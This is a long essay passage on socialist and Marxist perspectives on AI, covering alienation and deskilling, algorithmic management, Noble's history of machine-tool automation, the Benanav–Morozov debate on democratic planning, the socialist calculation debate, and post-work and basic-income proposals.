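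AI might spare Ana the dullest tasks, such as writing nearly the same form for the tenth time, and *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) suggests that this may reduce alienation. But Marx also asked whether a worker's activity belonged to her or to someone else. Ana gains some control over her day if she decides which features to write herself and which to delegate, but loses some if her manager sets the quota and the AI system fills her queue.

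When Ana works out how a feature should behave, she exercises the human capacity for free, conscious activity. If she still does this, AI has taken over little more than the typing. If the AI makes those decisions and she only checks for errors, her ability to design software may fade, which would fit Marx's 1844 claim that "the more ingenious labor becomes, the less ingenious becomes the worker."

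Finally, Ana may ask the AI the questions she used to ask her colleagues. If her manager ranks programmers by the number of features they approve, those colleagues become competitors. Her relationship with the company's owners also becomes harder to see, because the orders seem to come from a machine. In *Marx on AI*, the British economics writer Chris Dillow (2026) calls this an illusion and argues that people work only for those who own and control the algorithm.

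### Braverman's thesis

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman argued that managers take over the planning of work and leave workers to carry out instructions. He had done both kinds of work, first as a coppersmith, pipefitter and sheet-metal worker, and later as a publishing executive who helped to design office routines.

His main example was Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer who timed workers' movements and prescribed the most efficient ones. Monthly Review's *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI* gives Braverman's summary of Taylor's system, which had three principles:

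1. Managers make production independent of the workers' own skills.
2. They separate conception, the planning of the work, from its execution.
3. They use their monopoly over knowledge to control each step of the job.

Like Babbage, Taylor wanted to save on wages. He wrote that his system would reach its full potential only when almost all the machines were run by "men of smaller caliber and attainments", who cost less. The writer Cory Doctorow, whom Dillow quotes, thinks companies now sell AI to bosses as a way to fulfil this fantasy, by letting a manager who can't draw or balance the books order a picture or a set of accounts.

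The thesis fits some kinds of AI work much better than others. A warehouse worker who follows headset instructions about which box to lift next is doing what Braverman described. But the engineer who directed AI agents to rebuild GitHub's software kept much of the planning and handed over most of the execution, which is almost the reverse. Ana could end up in either position. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) cites research by Holm and Lorenz which found that AI reduces workers' autonomy at every skill level when it is used to give them orders.

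Some critics accused Braverman of longing for the days of the craftsman. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, he replied that he felt nostalgia only for "an age that has not yet come into being", in which workers would combine a craftsman's mastery with modern science. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that he also considered it simplistic to claim that all work becomes steadily simpler, although many readers have attributed this claim to him.

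### Resistance, consent and new skills

A more serious criticism is that Braverman made workers look passive. His successors developed labour process theory, which studies how employers turn the labour power they have bought into actual work. Andrew Friedman distinguished direct control, in which managers supervise every step, from "responsible autonomy", in which they give workers some freedom and count on them to use it for the firm. Most programmers have worked under responsible autonomy, which managers often need because workers resist direct control and because no one can write instructions for everything.

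Michael Burawoy asked why workers cooperate as much as they do. In the machine shop he studied, they made a game of beating their quotas for bonuses and prestige. The game gave them real satisfaction, but it also kept production going and led them to compete with one another instead of challenging the owners. In *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) found similar games among Amazon warehouse workers who learn to trick the systems that measure them.

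Other critics deny that skill is declining at all. Marx wrote that modern industry must replace the worker who repeats one trivial operation for life with a "fully developed individual" capable of many kinds of work. Braverman thought Marx meant that only socialism could do this. Adler (1990), in *Marx, Machines, and Skill*, thinks Marx may have expected skills to rise overall under capitalism, despite some cases of deskilling. On this reading, workers become able to overthrow capitalism partly because industry educates them. Adler also noted that many automated jobs require long training but are still boring. Ana's new job could easily be like this, since finding a subtle mistake in someone else's code is difficult even when it is dull.

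Sheila Cohen, in *A Labour Process to Nowhere*, objected that the whole debate had focused on managers' control instead of exploitation. A programmer with interesting work and an easy-going boss can still produce far more value than she receives in wages. This is a fair warning against assuming that better jobs would answer the socialist case, but control still matters to the people who work under it.

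### What programmers learn with AI

The best direct test of whether AI weakens skill is a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 people, mostly professional or freelance software developers, to do two tasks with Trio, a set of programming tools none of them had used before. Half could consult an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

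The AI group scored about four points lower out of 27, a difference that Shen and Tamkin put at 17 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, which is what someone in Ana's position has to do. AI did not save a significant amount of time on average, because some participants spent many minutes composing questions. It did help people finish, since four of the 26 without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did.

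Results within the AI group varied greatly with how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
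| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups in the table are tiny, and participants chose their own methods, so the more curious or capable ones may have used AI differently. Still, the results suggest that people can use AI and still learn. But they may find it hard to work without it. In one early trial, 35 per cent of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

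The experiment lasted about an hour and tested how people learn something new, so it can't show whether experienced programmers lose skills over several years. The AI assistant was an older model that answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss of knowledge with AI agents, which require less thought from the user. Both did the research at Anthropic or through its fellowship programme. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it has little to gain from this result.

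Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found differences in skill between successive cohorts of elite programmers. But the differences did not begin when AI tools came out, and a related gap in how the cohorts practised was largest on hard problems, where AI was weakest. Both findings are reasons not to blame AI for every weakness of programmers who started their careers after ChatGPT.

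### Taking orders from software

In algorithmic management, software does part of a manager's job, such as assigning tasks, setting targets and judging performance. It began on delivery and taxi apps and has spread to warehouses, shops and hospitals. Bowdler, Lahti, Jelenko and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work*, drew on 39 studies from 2022 to 2024. Workers in these studies commonly had too much to do, less freedom to decide how to do it and less time to talk to colleagues.

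In a survey of 27,250 workers across the European Union, each one-unit increase in the intensity of algorithmic management went with a 21 per cent rise in psychosocial risks, such as time pressure, and a 16.5 per cent rise in health problems. In another survey, of 5,141 workers in Nordic countries, stress was nearly twice as high under intensive algorithmic management as in workplaces without it. These are correlations, and employers may use such software most in jobs that were already stressful.

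Robots can make work safer in some ways and more dangerous in others. Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds* reports on a study by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran of more than 140 Amazon warehouses in the United States between 2016 and 2020. Warehouses with robots had 40 per cent fewer severe injuries, meaning those that cause people to miss work, but 77 per cent more minor ones, such as sprains and strains. At these rates, robots would reduce the total number of injuries only where severe injuries had been more than about 1.9 times as common as minor ones.

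George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) draws partly on thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. It reports that people who worked with robots found the job less exhausting and often preferred it to work in an older warehouse. But they had to pick items two or three times as fast in some cases, and the repetition left some of them burnt out. AI that writes code differs from robots that carry shelves, but both raise the question of who benefits when a machine takes over the hardest part of a job.

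Some experiments suggest that having software in charge does not by itself make people suffer. In a 2024 experiment on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, workers under an AI manager did not differ significantly from those under a human one in motivation, performance or their sense of fairness. The same study's survey found strong disapproval of replacing human managers with AI, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). UCLA Anderson Review describes field experiments from 2022 in which people considered the assignment of work fairer, and worked more productively, when an algorithm seemed to be making the decisions. People may not mind taking orders from software as much as they expect to. These results provide little evidence about what happens when an employer uses the software to double everyone's targets.

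### Is ownership the reason?

Evidence that AI makes a job worse does not show that private ownership is to blame. Eliana Como argues in International Viewpoint that the problem is the economic and power system, not technology itself. But if Ana's company had the same owners before and after it bought the AI system, comparing her old job with her new one can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the company's owners.

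A better test would compare workplaces that use the same AI under different owners. Suppose programmers rate their control over their work from 0 to 100. After both workplaces adopt AI, the average falls from 70 to 50 at Ana's company and from 75 to 65 at a cooperative. The cooperative's ten-point loss suggests that AI, or market competition, reduces control under either kind of owner. The company's extra ten-point loss could be due to ownership, or to differences between the programmers, since those who care about autonomy may be more likely to join cooperatives and to defend their autonomy once there. Following companies that convert into cooperatives would partly solve this problem.

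Public employers would provide a different comparison, because they do not need to make a profit but still have budgets to meet and managers who give orders. If AI made work as intense in a tax office as in a bank, profit would look less important than hierarchy. Union agreements would be more informative still, because they change how an employer may use AI without changing who owns it.

Bowdler and colleagues report that collective representation has helped workers limit algorithmic control and protect their privacy and discretion, and cite research on Germany and Norway. In Denmark, Lauersen, Larsen and Jakobsen studied warehouse software that tells workers through headsets what to lift. It distributed the lifting unevenly, which increased the risk of back pain for those with the heaviest loads. The researchers are developing an "Ergorithm" that shares the lifting more equally and gives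 employees some influence. Much of the harm evidently depends on what the software is designed to achieve, and employers can change that without changing who owns the company.

The Soviet example makes it hard to blame private ownership alone. Lenin condemned the "refined brutality" of Taylor's system but wanted Soviet industry to study and adapt it. Braverman concluded that the Soviet organisation of work "differs little" from that of capitalist countries. He thought managers had developed these methods for capitalist reasons and a poor country desperate to catch up had copied them, so the similarity did not prove that modern industry has to be run this way.

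Socialists can reply that Soviet workers never really controlled their factories, so the Soviet Union did not test common ownership. This is reasonable, but it changes the claim from one about ownership to one about control over the work. A strong union agreement may give workers more control than state ownership did.

Some effects probably don't depend on having an employer. The students who could not remember their code were not writing it for a company's profit. People learn by practising, so a cooperative whose members let AI do all their practice would have the same problem. Ownership could still affect how a workplace responds. If Ana spent two hours of a 40-hour week programming without AI, her company would give up 5 per cent of her time to maintain skills she might take to a competitor. A cooperative whose members expect to stay for decades has more reason to give up that time.

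### A feeling or a condition?

In a 2022 survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, about three in five AI users in finance and manufacturing said that AI had made their work more enjoyable. The survey came before ChatGPT and could not include people who had already lost their jobs. Socialists would still disagree about whether an equally positive survey without these defects counted against the charge of alienation.

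The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alienation* distinguishes subjective alienation, which people experience, from objective alienation, which prevents them from developing their abilities whether they notice or not. Social scientists often measure alienation by job satisfaction or absenteeism, which are closer to the subjective kind. Marx cared more about the objective kind. He usually expected the two to occur together, but he thought capitalists were objectively alienated and comfortable with it. Marcuse later said much the same of contented workers in rich countries.

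Burawoy criticised Braverman for concentrating on the objective features of work, as Anderson, Ling and Brophy note in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on Braverman's book. The German philosopher Rahel Jaeggi tries to explain alienation without Marx's account of human flourishing. She argues that people are alienated when they can't relate to their actions and roles as their own. In her view, Ana would be alienated if she approved code all day as though someone else were doing it, even if the job paid well and left her evenings free.

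Surveys of enjoyment miss some of what people lose. Both groups in Shen and Tamkin's experiment said they enjoyed the tasks, although one learned much less. Researchers can measure such losses directly by testing what workers can do without AI or recording which decisions they are allowed to make.

Ignoring what workers say about their work is risky. Braverman cites an American sociologist who was told by Soviet economists that studies of job satisfaction were irrelevant in a society where workers owned the means of production. If nothing workers say can count against the claim that they are alienated, a government that has declared alienation abolished can just as easily dismiss their complaints.

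## Can AI made for profit be put to socialist use?

Proposals for public ownership of AI companies, including some recent bills, assume that a new owner could make good use of what those companies have built. In many ways it could, because engineers can retrain an AI model far more easily than they can rebuild a factory. AI's dependence on huge data centres would be harder to change, and so would the habits people have formed around AI.

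Socialists have long disagreed about whether technology is neutral. Some see it as a tool that a new owner can redirect. Marx leaned this way in *Capital*, where he wrote that workers needed time and experience to distinguish between machinery and "its employment by capital". Others think a design carries the aims of the people who commissioned it. For example, armrests along the middle of a park bench keep people from sleeping on it, whoever owns the park.

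### Two ways to automate a lathe

The historian David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984) is the best-known attempt to show that owners' aims shape machines. It is about machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts. After the Second World War, American engineers had two ways to automate them.

In record-playback, which General Electric worked on in 1946 and 1947, a machinist made the first part by hand while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and playing the tape back produced copies. Each new type of part still needed a good machinist, so the skill stayed on the shop floor. In numerical control, a programmer in an office turned a drawing of the part into numbers on a punched tape. In theory, the person at the machine only had to load the metal and watch.

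Numerical control prevailed over the alternative. The US Air Force paid for its development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1949, and later bought more than 100 of the machines for its contractors. General Electric had been through a major strike in 1946, and Noble found engineers and managers who liked numerical control because it took decisions about speed and output away from machinists. He concluded that managers had passed over a cheaper method partly to gain this control. He also thought the Air Force's requirements and engineers' enthusiasm for a mathematically elegant system were important.

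Critics reply that numerical control was better for the work the Air Force wanted. Aircraft parts had curved surfaces that were very hard to cut by hand, and a recording preserved the machinist's mistakes. If a designer altered a part, a programmer could change a few numbers, but a machinist had to make the whole part again. Noble's defenders can rightly answer that record-playback never received comparable funding, so nobody knows how good it might have become. But that leaves his claim about the cheaper method unproven for complex parts.

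The new machines also gave managers less control than they had hoped. Noble himself reported that skilled machinists often had to step in when the tapes were wrong. In 1983 Gert Hartmann and colleagues found that West German firms using computerised machine tools let machinists do the programming more often than British firms did. In 1989 Paul Adler and Bryan Borys reviewed decades of research on the case and argued that the skills required had tended to rise. Noble's evidence is therefore stronger on how owners influence which machines engineers develop than on how those machines affect work.

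In 1961 the Italian Marxist Raniero Panzieri made a more sweeping argument against trade unionists and communists who regarded technical progress as neutral and blamed only its misuse. In his view, capitalists' need to command workers had shaped machinery from the start, so a planned economy that kept the same factories would still subject workers to that command. This is a useful warning about Soviet industry, but it can't explain why German and British firms used similar machines so differently.

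The philosopher Andrew Feenberg takes a middle position. He calls technology "ambivalent", because its design favours those in power but still allows other people to change it. One of his examples is Minitel, a network of terminals that the French telephone authority began distributing in the early 1980s for looking up information. Users turned it into a place to chat and flirt, and the authority adapted the system to suit them.

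### What a new owner could change

In The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI*, the technology critic Evgeny Morozov argues that language models have commercial decisions built into them. Companies trained them on cheaply gathered text and tuned them to sound plausible, and they charge for access by use. They also chose to make the chat window feel like a companion rather than a library, which encourages attachment.

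A new owner could reverse several of these decisions. Suppose a company earns more the longer pupils use its AI tutor. A school board that took over the tutor could retrain it to give hints instead of finished answers and to stop flattering pupils to keep them talking. Retraining a model like this costs a small fraction of what it cost to build, so in this respect AI is easier to redirect than a lathe.

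Changing the scale would be harder. If the best models need data centres that only a few organisations can afford, a public owner would inherit a highly centralised system. Replacing the training text would mean building a new model. The new owner would also need a reason to make such changes, which a state agency short of money might not have.

### Benanav's investment boards

Aaron Benanav tries to supply that reason with his plan for a socialist economy, which he set out in two *New Left Review* essays in 2025. *Más allá del capitalismo*, the Spanish version of the first essay, calls for strong democratic institutions that can pursue several goals at once. Benanav thinks capitalism pursues only profit and Soviet planning pursued only output. He wants sustainability, good work, care and free time to count as well, without being converted into a single score.

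People would receive credits, including a basic income, to spend on consumption. Firms would use a separate currency, points, to cover their running costs and buy supplies. As Benanav explains in The Ideas Letter, a firm could not turn leftover points into personal income or save them to finance its own growth. Successful firms would therefore not make anyone rich or give their managers control over future investment.

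That control would belong to an Investment Board in each sector, made up of technical experts and elected representatives of workers, consumers and the wider society. Firms would propose projects, and the board would choose among them. A public database called the Data Matrix would help people forecast how each choice would affect pollution, working conditions and the like. The database would have no decision-making power, and citizens could petition to change what it measures.

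In Benanav's example, any school could try existing AI tools using its ordinary budget, without the board's permission. But an AI application designed for a whole district's curriculum, with its own hardware and staff, might cost 20 to 30 million points of the 100 million the education sector has to invest that year. If it cost 25 million, and schools also wanted 40 million for repairs and 45 million for nurseries, the requests would total 110 million, and the board would have to publicly reject or shrink at least one of them.

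### Can people judge a technology that changes them?

Morozov doubts that people can decide what they want from AI in this way, because using it changes what they want. He points out that nobody voted to make talking to chatbots part of everyday life, and that people are working out what it means for authorship, teaching and intimacy as they go along.

Suppose the board approves the school project because it expects pupils to write better essays. After five years of writing with AI, teachers and pupils may have a different idea of what a good essay is, or may no longer care whether anyone can write one without it. They would then be judging the project by standards it had helped to form.

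Morozov wants many experiments instead of one set of boards. A city might run open models, trained on public documents, in its clinics and housing offices under rules set by residents. Artists and archivists might build models for endangered languages. People would live with these systems, then alter or abandon them.

Benanav replied that someone still has to choose between projects. Small experiments use few resources, but a citywide system needs computing power, energy and skilled staff that other projects need too, and Morozov had not explained who would allocate them. Benanav also denied that AI is special in changing people's values. Having a child or moving to another country changes them too, and people still have to decide whether to do either. His boards would choose between rival projects without ranking values in advance, and people would revise their priorities as they saw the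 results.

The exchange grew sharper in 2026, when Morozov wrote in *The Socialist Charcuterie Board* that he had been worried about alienation, not about boards slowing down innovation. He argued that rules making AI fair, private and energy-efficient could be admirable and still feel "designed over our heads". Benanav's firms would have to stay within their budgets or go into receivership, he added, so they would put efficiency first and treat care or sustainability as something else to deliver efficiently. He also complained that Benanav had no political strategy, and suspected that most people would choose colonising Mars over holding meetings about which lights to turn off.

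Benanav's argument about scarcity is stronger than Morozov's. Morozov objects that societies create many of their own scarcities and can sometimes find a way around a hard choice. But electricity that runs a data centre this winter can't also heat homes. Morozov concedes that he has offered a "mood board" instead of a blueprint, and he thinks designing blueprints is mostly a waste of effort, but his cities and cooperatives would still need a source of funding.

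Benanav only partly answers the problem of changing values. A board can reverse a decision, but it may see no reason to if everyone has come to like the result. It could guard against this by funding the school project in half the districts and regularly testing pupils in all of them without AI. This would reveal abilities that people had lost without noticing, but not how much those abilities matter.

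The charge about efficiency seems exaggerated, since a care home with too few staff has to avoid waste in any kind of economy. Morozov admits that nobody yet knows what it would mean to pursue care "caringly" instead. His complaint about alienation is more serious. Elections to a board give a teacher little say over the software in her classroom, and Benanav relies on the freedom of individual firms to make up for this. Neither Benanav nor Morozov explains how a society would get from capitalism to what he proposes.

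### Replacing the executives

Leif Weatherby, director of the Digital Theory Lab at New York University, thinks both men overlook how closely AI is tied to capitalist ideas. In *Automate the C-Suite*, published in The Ideas Letter, he traces machine learning to the mathematics of optimisation, which finds the highest or lowest value of a quantity within given limits. This mathematics developed in the 1940s alongside the economic theory that people maximise whatever they want. Weatherby argues that if business decisions are a matter of optimisation, the logical job for AI to take over is the chief executive's.

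He is describing a tendency, and when he asks whether society should do this, he answers "Probably not". Herzog (2026) similarly argues in *A modest proposal for the use of AI* that top managers already rely on aggregated data and have little contact with daily work.

Weatherby's main example is an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. Claude gave away a PlayStation, ordered a live fish and failed to make a profit, and adding a second model as chief executive didn't help much. Models have improved greatly since then, so these failures are weak evidence about what AI could manage now. Morozov objects that chief executives mainly raise money by telling persuasive stories, and doubts that an AI could get Saudi Arabia's rulers to write a billion-dollar cheque.

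A bigger problem for socialists is that Weatherby tends to treat executives and the wealthy as one group. Shareholders who replaced their chief executive with an AI system would save a large salary, still own the company and decide what the system optimised.

### Could computers replace markets?

Long before language models, economists debated whether a socialist economy could do without markets. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that its planners could not make rational decisions without them. If society owns all the mines, factories and railways, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. Without prices, planners who want to build a railway can't tell whether a tunnel or a longer route round the mountain uses up less of what people value. The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath, one of Benanav's inspirations, thought planners could compare the physical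 quantities directly, without a common unit.

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge needed to plan an economy is scattered among millions of people. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without needing to know why. A central planner would have to collect all the relevant facts, including some that people know from experience but can't easily put into words.

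The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell argued in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993) that computers had made detailed planning possible. If making a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and mining a tonne of coal uses a tenth of a tonne of steel, then the steelworks first need 50 tonnes of coal to supply 100 tonnes of steel for bridges. The mines then need 5 tonnes of steel, which takes another 2.5 tonnes of coal, and so on. The additions shrink quickly, and the totals settle at about 105.3 tonnes of steel and 52.6 of coal.

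The same method works for a whole economy because most products have few direct inputs. With 10 million products, 100 inputs for each and 20 rounds of additions, a computer does about 20 billion multiplications, which takes a modern laptop a minute or so. Cockshott and Cottrell would pay people in labour tokens, much like the certificates in Marx's Critique of the Gotha Programme. Planners would raise the token price of goods that ran short and lower the price of those that piled up. If a product sold for more than the labour it contained, they would make more of it.

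This convincingly answers anyone who thinks the calculations are too difficult. It does less to answer Hayek, because planners still need to know that steelmaking takes half a tonne of coal, and whether someone has found a way to do it with a third of a tonne.

### The Soviet network that never opened

The Soviet Union tried to computerise its planning and failed. In 1962 the mathematician Viktor Glushkov proposed what became OGAS, a national network that would link a main computer centre in Moscow to some 200 regional centres and up to 20,000 local ones. He also wanted it to replace cash with electronic payments, but was told to drop the idea.

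In October 1970 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, discussed the plan while Leonid Brezhnev and the prime minister were away. According to Glushkov, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, said he had seen computers at a poultry farm turn on lights and music to make hens lay more eggs, and suggested starting with simple uses like that. The leadership paid for separate systems in factories and ministries but not for the network that would have connected them.

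Soviet computers were scarce and often incompatible, but in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016) the historian Benjamin Peters mostly blames institutions for the failure to build a national network. The finance ministry and the statistical office both wanted to control the project. Ministries guarded their own data, and factory managers relied on hidden stocks and informal deals that a network carrying accurate data would have exposed. By contrast, Morozov says planners in Venezuela, Argentina and Peru partly implemented something like Benanav's Data Matrix half a century ago.

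### What AI adds to planning

AI weakens Hayek's objection more than faster computers did. It can read repair logs, suppliers' messages and sensor data that nobody has arranged in tables, so planners could learn much more about how production works. Big companies already plan internally on an enormous scale, as Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argued in *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019). However, Walmart can compare its plans with prices outside the company, which a fully planned economy could not do.

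AI doesn't remove the reasons to lie that helped defeat OGAS. A manager who expects to get an easier target by understating a factory's capacity will do so as readily to an AI system as to an official. The system might catch more of the lies, but some of the data it needs to catch them would come from the people it was checking.

Later defenders of markets also changed their argument. Morozov quotes the economists James Buchanan and Viktor Vanberg, who wrote in 1991 that even an all-knowing and benevolent planner "cannot create that which is not there". They meant that new goods depend on ideas nobody has had yet, and that markets let people try them out. AI now produces new ideas too, including proofs that mathematicians had failed to find. But a planner with a million AI-generated recipes would still need people to taste the food, and some way to let unpopular experiments go ahead.

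AI also cannot settle what an economy is for. Weatherby quotes the computer scientist Ben Recht on this point: "you can't optimize a trade-off." Suppose one plan provides 1,000 homes and 50 clinics, and another provides 800 homes and 70 clinics. A computer can reject a third plan with only 800 homes and 50 clinics, but choosing between the first two depends on how much people value homes and clinics.

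AI therefore makes planning more feasible without making it democratic. Benanav's proposal depends less on AI than Cockshott and Cottrell's, because he would keep markets for everyday purchases and plan only large investments.

### Refusal or takeover

Some socialists would rather stop AI than take it over. They often invoke the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot", since many of them attacked only employers who used machines to cut pay or make shoddy goods. Hollywood writers pursued a similar aim peacefully when they went on strike in 2023. They won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI but lets them use it with a studio's consent.

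Others refuse AI more broadly. The left-wing American magazine Current Affairs promises in *Why We're Banning AI* to remain "handmade". An article in Waging Nonviolence (2026), drawn from a forthcoming series of ten reasons for the left to resist AI, argues that technology companies spend heavily on advertising to make accepting AI feel inevitable. People can refuse AI even if they think it works. Brian Merchant, who has written a history of the Luddites, accepted in a conversation published by the Carnegie Endowment that AI can write code.

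In *How to Survive Artificial Intelligence*, Griziotti (2026) places AI within a system of extraction, surveillance and war, and cites Israel's use of software to select targets. His alternatives include data cooperatives and community-run networks, though he calls such experiments fragile and partial. The case for refusal is much stronger for uses such as target selection than for spell-checking, because a new owner might have no good reason to keep a targeting system. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue that protesters who treat AI as a single thing unintentionally reinforce the companies' hype.

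The Trotskyists of the World Socialist Web Site favour takeover and launched their own chatbot, Socialism AI, in December 2025. When the film historian Tony Williams objected, the site published *Science vs. suspicion and fear* (2025), an open letter that attributed his rejection to misconceptions common among academics and artists. The chatbot wrote *Socialism AI answers the New York Times* (2026), which argued that the question is "not yes or no to AI, but who controls it". Socialism AI is only a small test of takeover, because a group can put its politics into a chatbot without controlling the chips, data centres or training that AI depends on.

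Despite its title, Zhao Levi's *Anti-AI Manifesto* (2026), a June letter to the socialist magazine Cosmonaut, belongs with the arguments for taking AI over. Levi defined the enemy as the AI industry, meaning capitalists' project of entwining AI with the rest of the economy. Levi rejected blanket opposition to the technology and dismissed individual boycotts as having "no revolutionary potential".

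Levi argued that AI and other modern technology have shown that scarcity, class and alienation can be abolished, yet under capitalism have made inequality and alienation worse. In Levi's view, no AI system, however advanced, would let society skip the struggle to build socialism, but under socialism AI could make possible a higher stage "where labor itself is abolished", by which Levi seems to mean the end of most necessary work. The manifesto urged its readers to join a democratic socialist party, organise at work and accept that violence is necessary to establish democracy. Levi assumed that Cosmonaut's readers already did all this, and asked them to read and spread the manifesto.

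The manifesto also proposed dual power, a term from the Russian Revolution for institutions that rival the existing state. *AI Socialism* (Chapman, 2026) describes this as unions resisting harmful uses of AI while cooperatives and public bodies build alternatives. Chapman suggests, for example, that a nurses' union could help run software that writes up patients' notes, and prevent it from being used to override nurses' judgement or sell patients' records.

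In September Levi published a self-criticism, also in Cosmonaut. According to Chapman's summary, Levi had announced a revolutionary answer in the manifesto before any organisation was able to debate and adopt one. Levi now wants the Democratic Socialists of America, the country's largest socialist organisation, to set up a national working group to draft proposals on AI for its 2027 convention. This is a sensible correction, since a programme for democratic control of AI is hard to take seriously if one person wrote it.

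Chapman also objects to the manifesto's idea of a single AI "caretaker" that might do most of a society's necessary work. Levi offered it only as an example to criticise. Chapman asks who could challenge such a system's decisions, inspect its errors or leave it, and prefers elected councils of workers and users, with several public providers. These providers would have to duplicate some very expensive equipment, but a hospital that distrusted one system could switch to another.

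## Will automation bring communism by itself?

Automation probably will not bring communism by itself, and the writers most often accused of thinking it will have called for political action. Machines could make many goods very cheap, but the owners of those goods would still not have to give them away. Full automation would also deprive workers of the strike, which has been one of their main ways of forcing owners to share.

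### From free copies to free goods

The claim concerns communism in the sense of distribution by need. It has five steps, though no single author puts it quite this way:

1. Machines do almost all the work, including building, powering and repairing other machines.
2. The marginal cost of most goods, meaning the cost of making one more, falls almost to zero.
3. Competition brings prices down to that cost, so prices no longer limit who gets what.
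4. Employers have no reason to pay wages, and people no longer need wages to live.
5. Since meeting another person's need costs almost nothing, society distributes goods by need.

The first two steps are technical. The third also depends on law, because prices fall to cost only where rivals are legally allowed to copy and sell a product. The fourth is partly technical. Machines can remove an employer's reason to pay wages, but people stop needing wages only when the things they need are free. If wages disappear ten years before prices do, people will spend those years without money while food still costs money. The fifth step is a political decision.

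The reasoning works best for information, which people can copy at almost no cost. Suppose a company spends $1 billion training an AI model, and each answer then costs it a tenth of a cent. To recover the billion over a trillion answers, the company must charge two-tenths of a cent per answer. If rivals could copy the model freely, competition would push the price down to a tenth of a cent, and the company would never recover its billion. A private company therefore needs secrecy or legal protection to keep rivals from copying the model and undercutting its price.

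### What the post-work writers proposed

The British journalist Paul Mason put this conflict at the centre of *PostCapitalism* (2015), which builds on Marx's "Fragment on Machines". Mason argued that information goods undermine prices and that companies survive by building monopolies around these goods. His model for the future was Wikipedia, whose volunteers produce something useful without being paid or selling it. He expected "networked" individuals to replace the working class as the force that ends capitalism.

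Mason's version comes closest of the socialist ones to claiming that automation will bring communism by itself. Owen Hatherley wrote in the London Review of Books that Mason showed a belief in historical necessity that most Marxists have learned to find embarrassing. But Mason also wanted governments to tax the market economy to pay for a basic income, and to use state planning to replace fossil fuels.

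Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams had much less faith in networks. In *Inventing the Future* (2015), they criticised protest camps and local campaigns as "folk politics", which values taking part above winning. They argued that the left should demand full automation, along with a shorter working week, a basic income and a weaker work ethic. They wanted it to copy the Mont Pelerin Society, a group of free-market thinkers who had prepared their policies long before governments were ready to adopt them in the 1970s.

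Aaron Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019) promises the most. Bastani expects robots to do the work, solar power to supply almost free energy, and asteroids to provide minerals. Gene editing would prevent inherited diseases, and people would eat meat grown without animals. He thinks earlier attempts at communism failed partly because this technology did not exist. He too has a political programme, which includes winning elections, steering local public spending towards cooperatives, and making housing and transport free public services. The reviewer Mark Featherstone nevertheless complained that the book lacked "a theory of power, class struggle, and revolution".

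The Argentine Marxist economist Paula Bach (2021), in *Can Technology Alone Propel Us Beyond Capitalism?*, makes a subtler criticism of all three books. She accepts that their authors want political change, but thinks they treat technology as a force that develops independently of who owns it. Srnicek and Williams, for example, want full automation to come first, within capitalism. Bach replies, following Marx, that owners would turn the time saved into more surplus labour, often in new jobs that meet no real need. Srnicek and Williams could answer that they see no way to change everything at once, and that a shorter working week and a basic income would put people in a better position to demand more.

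### Cheques from the government

Company leaders rely more heavily on the technology. In November 2025 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told an investment forum in Washington that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years. At the White House in September 2026 he called an "age of abundance" with universal high income the most likely result of AI. *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he also said jobs would evolve rather than disappear. By December he was promising a "universal epic income" in 5 to 10 years. *Meet Elon Musk's AI version of universal basic income* (Gioino, 2026) points out that Musk had not explained who would pay for it, and that the Tesla robots it depends on had entered production only in October.

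Even these forecasts include a political step. Rajan's *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (2026) quotes Musk's call for "checks issued by the Federal government". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would rather give everyone "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates", which he calls universal basic wealth.

Paying each of the roughly 270 million American adults $50,000 a year would cost $13.5 trillion, which is more than twice what the federal government collects now and over 40 per cent of national output. If robots doubled output, the cost would fall to a little over 20 per cent of output. Technology could therefore make the promise affordable, but Congress would still have to vote for it, against opposition from whoever expected to pay.

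### Keeping cheap goods scarce

Owners can keep a price high long after a product has become cheap to make. In 2013 the American company Gilead introduced sofosbuvir, a drug that cures most cases of hepatitis C, at $84,000 for a 12-week course. Researchers estimated that manufacturers could produce a course for $68 to $136. Gilead's patents accounted for most of the difference.

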